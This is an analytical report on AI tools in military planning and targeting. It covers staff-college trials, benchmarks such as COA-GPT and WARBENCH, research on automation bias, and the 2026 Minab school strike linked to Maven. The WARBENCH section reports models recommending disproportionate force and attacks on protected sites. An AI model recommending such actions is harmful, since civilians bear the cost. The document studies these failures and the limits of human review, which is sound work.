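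These scores have no human benchmark, because a staff needs a week or more to write such a brief and nobody wrote one for comparison. The 3,000-word limit also forced some omissions, and removing it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. A language model graded the briefs, and it agreed only moderately with four experienced planners, about as well as they agreed with one another. Even so, the results suggest that the students and the agents may have left out many of the same things, which would make the staff college's 90% less impressive.

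A better-designed comparison may exist. In an item about an e-book from Scale AI, the company behind MA-Bench, *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a claim that planning teams with AI finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups and did work that was at least as good. The item doesn't name the organisation that ran the test or give the number of teams. If the claim is accurate, the time saved is well below the 60% in the staff college trial.

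### Wargaming at the staff college

Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes how the college used an AI agent as a wargame umpire in November 2025. Two groups, totaling 32 officers, planned a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. Each turn, they entered their units' tasks and positions in a spreadsheet, and the agent returned a report of 800 to 1,200 words on losses, movements and supplies. The groups completed nine turns in total in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two each. In the sixth turn, the agent found a coming fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed.

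The officers using AI identified 40% more risks and possible changes to the plan than the teams working by hand. Their groups played more than twice as many turns on average, so they found fewer per turn. The benefit probably came from having time to play further into the campaign. The officers also had to correct the agent repeatedly, for example when it underestimated how many missiles the enemy could fire at once. Instructors and students who took part wrote the account, and they want AI-enabled wargaming to become the default at the college.

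In another of the college's trials, the umpire's rulings depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Weist, Kepley and a fellow student report in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* that describing every friendly action in detail produced results favouring the friendly side. A shorter prompt, giving only the main effort and key tasks, produced outcomes the staff found more realistic.

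In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The agent ruled that the battalion would keep 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%. The officers thought this far too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, they learned that the agent had counted on fully effective artillery and air support, while they had unconsciously assumed that the support would achieve little. They ran the turn again with weaker support:

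| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Weist and his co-authors conclude that the agent's original logic was sound, but the reruns show only that its answers move in a sensible direction when the assumptions change. All four numbers could still be too high. The exercise was useful because it exposed an assumption the officers hadn't known they were making. They found it only because they distrusted the first answer enough to question it.

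### Where planners chose to use AI

The Marine Corps gave a small number of staff college students a language model during four planning exercises in 2024–25 and left them largely free to decide when to use it. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on student surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used the model most in mission analysis, when they were gathering ideas, and less in later steps. The few who kept using it reported getting better answers later on, perhaps because they had become more skilled or were more enthusiastic from the start.

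Students also used the model mainly outside their own specialities. An artillery officer was much more eager to consult it when his role in the exercise was supply or information planner. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they often found its answers redundant and tended to ask one another instead. Consulting the model on unfamiliar subjects is a sensible way to fill gaps in knowledge, but it meant that students relied on the model most where they were least able to spot its mistakes. Chapa and Cantu measured use and opinions and did not compare the finished plans, so their finding doesn't show that the model was better at mission analysis than at later steps.

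After an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026, an air assault brigade of the 101st Airborne Division similarly found AI useful for some staff work but ill-suited to tactical planning. Each staff section had its own chatbot, based on language models that the brigade had trained on military doctrine. The commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* that AI helped with mission analysis and let the brigade issue a warning order in under half an hour. A warning order gives subordinate units early notice of a mission. AI also processed more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources in ten days.

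Bell did not use AI to develop courses of action, because he believes that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", but he would use it to test courses of action that people had written. The staff used some of the time that AI saved them for wargaming. The battalions received their orders 72 hours early, which let them rehearse and build extra obstacles. Their defence held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempted breach with robots. No comparable brigade fought the same battle without AI, so other causes may explain the success. Bell's view of course-of-action development is also a commander's judgement, not the result of a measured comparison.

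Other evidence supports him, at least for the models of the time. For *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted a Palantir platform to draft battalion plans and tested it on scenarios created by senior military professionals. The platform produced effective plans for some scenarios, but its outputs were inconsistent, it had trouble interpreting data and it couldn't produce adequate graphics.

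### Officers and models on the same battles

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) gave the same ten battle scenarios to three language models and six officers. The officers ranged from new second lieutenants to colonels with more than 32 years' service. The researchers removed names, dates and places so that the models couldn't recall the battles. The models and officers had to assess both sides, propose strategies, adapt to a surprise such as a supply failure, and explain the outcome.

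For each battle, the researchers listed about 30 facts and counted how many each answer stated. They combined this count with a penalty for false statements in an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. An answer with 25 of 30 facts and two false statements would score about 0.88.

| Participant | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Best officer (a captain) | 0.893 |
| Colonels, on average | 0.879 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 |
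| OpenAI o3 | 0.865 |
| Second lieutenants, on average | 0.848 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.806 |

Claude took about 56 seconds per scenario, while the second lieutenants took about 2 hours 40 minutes. All participants correctly named the winner of every battle, so that question was too easy to show differences between them. The researchers judged the officers better at using terrain and Claude better at tracing the wider consequences of a decision.

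The small gap between the best officer and the best model is limited evidence of how well either can plan. The scores measure how many listed facts an answer contains, and someone can explain a battle well without being able to plan one. Each model answered five times in separate sessions, but only the fifth answer counted. The researchers say that they set this rule in advance, and also that the fifth answers were the most complete. Because the sessions were separate, there is no reason to expect the fifth answer to be better than the first, and choosing it for completeness would favour the models. The "ground truth" is also doubtful. The paper calls all ten battles historical, but they come from a maker of miniature wargames, and one is a fictional clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany in 1977.

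The US Army's COA-GPT had to produce plans that a simulator could run. In tests by Goecks and Waytowich (2024), GPT-4 Turbo and a version of GPT-4 that could read images each planned an attack across a river in a modified copy of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that was lost or retreated over a bridge. The best version of COA-GPT had an average score 3.4% lower than a human expert's and lost more of its own units.

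The expert and COA-GPT each had an advantage. The expert could redirect units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, which may explain its higher losses. But the best version of COA-GPT had received human advice, including an instruction to split the main force and send both halves towards the enemy artillery. Its results therefore test its ability to turn a commander's idea into orders more than its ability to come up with one. The enemy mostly waited in fixed positions, so a plan could score well without allowing for an opponent who adapts.

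COA-GPT has since changed a good deal. In July 2026 soldiers tried it in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, where leaders could direct its AI agents by drawing on a shared map. Drawing on the map might reduce the spatial problems Bell described, but the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) gives no performance results.

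### Whether drafted plans respect legal limits

A fast, feasible plan can still be unlawful. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The scenarios included human shields, protected sites, and military targets next to civilian facilities. The study measured compliance as the share of legal constraints that a model's recommendations respected.

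| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large open-weight models | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites accounted for 27%. Models whose output mentioned the relevant constraints more often also complied more often, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to identify the constraint. The small models matter because a unit without a reliable connection may have to use one. Compressing them to run faster lowered their compliance, which fell from 31% to 7.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

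The tactical quality of the recommendations also fell in harder settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 in open country but 0.80 in cities, where civilians and protected buildings complicate decisions.

Three military law experts wrote the grading checklists, and three of the nine language models under test used them to grade the answers. For proportionality, a checklist is a proxy measure, so a score of 92% means agreement with the checklist and doesn't establish that 92% of the decisions were lawful. No officers or military lawyers took the test, so nobody knows how a human staff would have scored.

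The design of such tests can also affect how aggressive the models appear. *WARBENCH* let models write their own recommendations, but *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) gave them a menu of 30 actions, 15 of which involved the use of force. The paper acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. Planning software that shows a model or an officer a fixed list of options could have the same effect.

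### Which steps gained, and what the scores miss

Gains were most consistent in tasks that turn documents into other documents, such as writing mission statements and warning orders. Wargaming also improved, mainly because staffs could play more turns. Graphics were a weakness in both trials that tested them. In MA-Bench, which included some of the newest models, the models still struggled to infer what the documents left unsaid. Most of the other results come from GPT-4.1, o3 or older models, so the failures with maps may not apply to newer models.

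The evidence on using AI to draft courses of action conflicts. DASH-3 found a large advantage for AI, but Bell wouldn't use it at all. The most likely explanation is that they used different tools. The DASH-3 companies built software for the task, which calculated routes, fuel and timing from prepared data, while Bell's brigade had language models trained on doctrine. If so, both groups may have fairly summarized what they saw, even though one concluded that AI can draft plans and the other that language models can't.

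Faster planning helped the battalions at Fort Polk by giving them three more days to prepare. But a count of workable plans covers only part of what a staff looks for. Doctrine also requires a plan to keep losses and use of resources acceptable and to differ clearly from the alternatives, and the 300 or so options per problem in DASH-2 could have been small variations on a single idea. A feasible plan may also still fail against an enemy who anticipates it. Of these trials, only the Fort Polk exercise tested a plan against a live opponent, and people had written that course of action. A more informative test would have human staffs, AI tools and mixed teams plan the same operation, then play out the plans against an opposing team that doesn't know who wrote them.

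## Why people trust machine advice too much or too little

The trials of AI-drafted plans mostly measured the drafts rather than how well officers judge them. Officers can follow advice that is wrong, which is automation bias, or reject advice that is right or better than their own judgement, which is algorithm aversion. The same officer can make both mistakes, and a general warning to be sceptical may only replace automation bias with algorithm aversion. A headquarters needs appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

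### How automation bias develops

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave an influential account of automation bias in 1996. They described it as using a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) adopts. An intelligence officer without software might watch the drone video, compare two reports and phone the unit that sent them. With software, the officer may read "rocket launcher, 0.9" and move on without opening the reports, and so miss any evidence in them against the label.

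People also pay less attention when a machine rarely fails. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot driving software and wrote that he had missed exits because he was immersed in emails and calls, though he added that he didn't recommend this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot came within weeks. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts.

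Checking also takes effort, and the return on that effort falls as the machine improves. Suppose a check takes *c* minutes and always finds an error if there is one, and an undetected error costs *L* minutes of later work. If the machine is wrong with probability *e*, checking saves time only when

eL > c.

If checking a machine's answer takes two minutes and fixing a missed error takes an hour, checking saves time overall when the machine is wrong 10% of the time (an average of 6 minutes of rework avoided per check) but not when it is wrong 1% of the time (0.6 minutes). An officer who stops checking a very accurate supply forecast may therefore be behaving sensibly, but skipping checks is reckless when an error could kill a family. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, cites evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer is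 worth much more to them than the effort of finding it. However, a staff officer who has approved 300 routine items without checking may not notice that the next one is different.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer who approves a strike on a bus that the software has mislabelled as a launcher commits an error of commission. If the software fails to mark a real launcher and the officer therefore never looks at that part of the image, the officer commits an error of omission. Asking people to approve every recommendation gives them a chance to catch the wrong label, but not the unmarked launcher, because the software made no recommendation about it.

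More accurate automation can make people worse at catching its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Even so, a more accurate program can leave fewer errors in the plan. Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and its reviewer misses 40. After an upgrade it makes only 20 errors, and the reviewer, who now sees few mistakes, misses 16. That is fewer missed errors, but the share missed has risen from 40% to 80%. This becomes dangerous when conditions change. If new enemy decoys push the program back to 100 errors and the reviewer still misses 80% of them, 80 errors get through, twice as many as before the upgrade.

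### Why people reject good advice

A visible failure can lead people to distrust a system that is usually right, according to research that Horowitz and Kahn cite. Even a program that is 95% accurate makes about one mistake a day if it answers 20 questions a day, so every user soon encounters one.

Self-confidence also affects how much people rely on an AI. In 2022 experiments by Leah Chong and colleagues, confident participants tended to reject the AI's input unfairly, while those who doubted themselves relied on it more. Some participants blamed themselves for bad results and kept relying on an AI that was performing poorly. Officers who differ in self-confidence may therefore make opposite mistakes with the same software.

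Governments have paid more attention to automation bias than to aversion. The US-led political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin attribute the imbalance partly to people's tendency to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results are the same. A wrong strike made on a program's advice leads to an inquiry, but there may be none if an officer ignores a correct warning and an enemy launcher escapes, even if the launcher kills as many people the next day.

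An officer may overrule a machine for a good reason, such as knowing that a bridge has just collapsed, so overruling alone does not show aversion to machine advice. To identify aversion, researchers need to know whether the advice was right and what the officer would have decided without it.

### How researchers measure reliance

Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't show whether they rely on it too much or too little, because trust is an attitude, while reliance is what someone does with a particular piece of advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or use one they distrust because they have no alternative. Counting how often people agree with a machine is also misleading, since they may have reached the same answer on their own.

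Most recent experiments therefore record a first answer, show the advice and then ask for a final answer. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for such experiments, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, also use:

- Relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice) ÷ (all wrong first answers followed by right advice).
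- Relative self-reliance = (right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice) ÷ (all right first answers followed by wrong advice).

Automation bias lowers relative self-reliance, and algorithm aversion lowers relative AI reliance. A perfect user scores 1 on both. Both measures leave out cases where the user's first answer matches the advice, because there is no way to tell whether the advice had any influence.

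Suppose an analyst decides whether each of 100 vehicles is a launcher, and software then gives an answer. Both are right about 60 vehicles and both are wrong about 10. Only the analyst is right about another 10, and only the software is right about the remaining 20. The analyst switches to the software's answer in 12 of those 20 cases, so relative AI reliance is 12/20 = 0.6. The analyst keeps the right answer in 7 of the 10 cases where only the analyst was right, so relative self-reliance is 7/10 = 0.7. The analyst finishes with 60 + 12 + 7 = 79 right answers.

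| User | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Always follows the software | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| The analyst in the example | 0.6 | 0.7 | 79 |
| Accepts only right advice | 1 | 1 | 90 |

The analyst gains nine right answers from the software but still does slightly worse than the software alone, the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found on average. The two scores show that the analyst missed eight of the other 11 attainable answers through algorithm aversion and three through automation bias. A trainer needs this breakdown, which final accuracy alone would not provide, because advising the analyst to "trust the software more" could lose some of the seven answers that the analyst rightly kept.

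These measures come mostly from experiments on non-experts. Only two of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested people with expertise in the subject or in AI.

### Experience with AI and willingness to switch

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults on a simple military task, with about 1,000 people from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using a guide to features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten trials under time pressure, with parts of the aircraft hidden.

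In most trials, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. They did so more often on hard trials and less often if they had done well in practice. When the advice came from an AI, switching also varied with participants' background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The statistical model predicted that people with the least background would switch in 20% of trials, those in the middle in 25% and those with the most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.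 In their view, complete novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts use it appropriately.

The rise in switching from novices to people with some background fits the theory, but the evidence about experts is weak. The model's published coefficients give a switching rate of 16% only at an index of 1. Nobody in the sample scored above 0.9, where the same equation gives about 19%, roughly the novices' rate. The switching rate is also an imperfect measure of bias, because it counts people who use right advice to correct a wrong answer the same as people who abandon a right answer.

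### The West Point study

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. This time they looked at whether the advice was right. They used only the easier trials, because in the harder ones a key feature was completely hidden, so nobody could have checked the advice by eye.

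| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after right advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to AI. Its figures are higher because it covers only trials with wrong advice, where automation bias was possible. The first two percentages are shares of all trials, and the advice was right in about half of those. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials. About 258 of those trials would have had wrong advice, which gives a rate of about 8%. For civilians, the rate is 143 out of about 796, or 18%. By either calculation, cadets made this mistake less than half as often.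 However, the cadets' estimate is based on few errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser's description mentioned extensive testing, which made almost no difference to civilians. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it didn't help here because the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other.

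Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude from the second row of percentages that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms. They acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine. A bigger problem is that the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a person's first answer. It was meant to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted that answer, but the count of 516 for cadets is close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets did five easy trials, and four-ninths of trials had AI advice, which gives about 524. The same calculation for civilians gives 1,560, close to the reported 1,592. If all these trials were included, cadets "rejected" right advice in 229 of about 258 cases, or nearly 90%. It is more likely that many of them had already given the right answer and had nothing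 to change.

The similar rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are therefore poor evidence that the two groups were equally averse. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for civilians. If first answers in the main trials were just as accurate, cadets needed the correct advice in about 59 cases and rejected it in about 30 (half), while civilians needed it in about 382 and rejected it in about 304 (80%). These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

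Other differences between the groups make it hard to tell whether military training made the cadets better at resisting wrong advice. The civilians lived in nine countries and took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that the time gap matters little because the task doesn't depend on technical knowledge, but the gap could still affect how people react to an AI adviser.

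They also suggest that cadets have moved past the beginner's stage of overconfidence, since their AI background index averaged 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. But the regression found no link between AI background and following wrong advice. The earlier model predicts the most switching at an index of about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average, although the two studies weighted the index differently. It is unclear why the cadets differed from the civilians.

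The experiment covers only errors of commission, because the adviser never failed to flag an aircraft that participants should have noticed. The adviser was also much less accurate than a working system. It was right half the time on a two-way question, which provides no information, so participants who could do better than chance on their own would have done best to ignore it. They couldn't know that in advance. Ten trials also can't show what happens to an officer's attention after six months with software that is nearly always right.

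### What surveys of officers can show

Evidence on serving officers comes mainly from surveys about trust. Paul Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2025) studied attitudes in the US military using a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random. He and Robert Sparrow had earlier surveyed cadets. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, this work shows that soldiers trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

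This is mildly reassuring about which systems officers would want to adopt, but it doesn't show whether a tired officer would spot a wrong recommendation. The West Point data illustrate the gap between attitudes and behaviour. Cadets and civilians had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet civilians followed wrong advice more than twice as often. In the regression, a person's trust score also did not predict whether they made this mistake.

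Civilians and cadets did differ sharply on whether AI is more accurate than people. Civilians who thought so outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points. Cadets were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers, so a single trust score hides much of the difference between the groups.

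Seniority may not protect officers from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendations. But in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Experience may help people recognise bad advice but make them less watchful when no alarm sounds. The aircraft experiment's results from 22-year-old cadets are a weak guide to how commanders behave until someone repeats it with majors and colonels.

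### Neglecting how rare the target is

People also misjudge advice because they ignore the base rate, which is how common something is before any test. Von Felten and colleagues use the example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. Even doctors often give a figure close to 80%, because they confuse the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. An officer could make the same mistake with the detector described earlier. It found 90% of launchers, but where launchers were rare, only about 27% of its alerts were right.

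Biased software can make this worse. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from an AI. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases, as might happen if developers collected records during an outbreak. People were worse at judging when to rely on the unbalanced version, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. With the balanced version, they got better over time at judging when to rely on it. The study was small and used untrained people, but military developers face a similar problem, because they need many pictures of launchers to train a detector that will mostly be used on images of trucks.

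Base rates also help explain why the Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, while Patriot units engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, or only about one for every 20,000 sorties. But because enemy targets were so rare, these incidents made up two of its eleven engagements, which matches the 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

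### Patriot, the Vincennes and Petrov

The Patriot shootdowns are the standard military example of automation bias. Writers often discuss them alongside two Cold War incidents. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false missile alarm, and in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

| | Patriot, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 | Petrov, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine output | Friendly aircraft classified as missiles | An aircraft climbing, with no verdict on its type | Five US missiles approaching |
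| Was it right? | No | Yes, about the climb | No |
| Human response | Crews trusted the classification | Crew reported a descending fighter and fired | Petrov reported a false alarm |
| Means of checking | Poor links to other units | Altitude figures on nearby consoles | Ground radar, but only after some minutes |

A Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22–23 March 2003, and Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Three airmen died. The software had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in at least some of the incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement despite the error.

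The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software, which made sense against a heavy missile attack but not in a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in following other air traffic had "atrophied".

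Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft worked very badly, and Patriot batteries had weak connections to other radars. According to The Register (2004), Britain's findings on the Tornado described inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology but lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft. A more sceptical crew would have had reason to hesitate but few ways to check the software.

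The Vincennes case is more complicated than many accounts suggest. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use the incident as an example of algorithm aversion. In their version, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe it similarly.

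The US Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), contradicts an important part of this account. In his endorsement, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a human judgement. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but several sailors believed it was descending towards the ship. The aircraft had reached more than 12,000 feet when the captain decided to fire.

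The displays made that mistake easier to make. Individual consoles showed the altitude as a number, but the large screens used by the captain and his senior officers had no symbol to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain had set his screen to follow the gunboats, so he depended on what others told him about the aircraft. A sailor had also labelled the aircraft an F-14 on the large display, which put a human guess on the same screen as the radar's measurements.

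That guess began with a military identification signal. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the signal came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, but an operator wrongly matched it to the plane taking off. A sailor checked the airline timetable but found no matching flight, partly because Flight 655 was late. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain then had less than a minute to make his final decision.

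The officer advising the captain on air threats could have read the rising altitude on the console in front of him, but he told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested that, once a sailor was convinced he was watching an attack, his mind could reject information that didn't fit. This is closer to neglecting accurate data than to algorithm aversion, because the crew had no machine recommendation to reject. Among the reviewers, the regional commander thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, while the chairman doubted that it settled the decision.

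On 26 September 1983 Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow, had to decide whether to trust a new satellite system when it reported one US missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service. Ground radar later showed no missiles, and investigators blamed the alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

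Petrov in effect used a base rate, since a fault in a new system was far more likely than an American attack with five missiles. He had also helped to develop the centre's procedures and knew the system's weaknesses, whereas most Patriot operators did not know the weaknesses of theirs. But he is famous because he was right, and much of the story rests on his own later accounts. If the United States had launched a small first strike designed to look like a malfunction, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a correct warning.

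## Human review of AI output in recent wars

Petrov had to judge one alarm, but a headquarters may have to approve 1,000 targets in a day at the start of an air campaign. Checking each target for 30 minutes would take 500 hours, or 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. This calculation only illustrates the load, because staffs prepare parts of their target lists months or years ahead.

A large command can probably find 63 people, but it may have only a few specialists in a subject such as civilian harm. One specialist reviewing all 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without sleep, would have 86 seconds for each. A team of ten splitting the list would have about 14 minutes for each. Rare mistakes also become likely in a list this long. If 99.9% of the entries are right, it will include one mistake on average.

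*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post investigation that the Philadelphia Inquirer carried in March, reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had hit 5,500 targets in the war with Iran by 11 March. That was the twelfth day of the war, so the average was about 460 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July 2026 commentary, puts the US total at 13,500 strikes, almost all of them supported by Maven. At an error rate of one in 1,000, 13 or 14 of those strikes would have hit the wrong target.

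Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That can be true whether an officer studies one target for an hour or approves forty in a minute.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The US military has investigated the strike but published no findings. Most of what is known about its cause comes from satellite images and unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

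The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, satellite images show that a wall has separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

The US target database still listed the building at Minab as a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the database, MIDB, as dating from the 1980s and still relying heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but that tool wasn't linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other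 people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

Every entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. For this one it was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which The New York Times (2026) says had focused more on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles.

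In the weeks before the war, staff added hundreds of locations to the target list. It is unclear whether the Minab school was one of them or had been on the list for years. The staff's targeting platform displayed warnings that some of the intelligence was old and needed rechecking. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

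Maven's role is harder to establish. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that, in planning for the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But Human Rights Watch (2026), citing the New York Times on the preliminary inquiry, says that Central Command officers created the coordinates for this strike from outdated DIA data. The New York Times also reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model that works with Maven, does not create targets directly. If these accounts are all correct, Maven probably passed on an incorrect entry rather than generating one.

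The most detailed account comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which drew on officials involved in the unpublished inquiry. Erfan (2026) summarises it at length in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. With Maven, staff built and vetted proposed target lists in minutes rather than hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected the software to flag the stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it did not. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had warned that officers might make this assumption.

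Accounts disagree about what "1,000 targets" on the first day means. Erfan says US forces struck that many, while The Decoder says Claude, used inside Maven, suggested that many. The difference matters for judging human review because people can reject suggested targets. If the suggested targets were the same as those struck, reviewers rejected almost none, but no published evidence shows that they were the same.

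No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, and most of the staff who might have questioned the target had already gone. Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts of roughly 90% to the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the command refilled only a handful of posts during operations in Iran.

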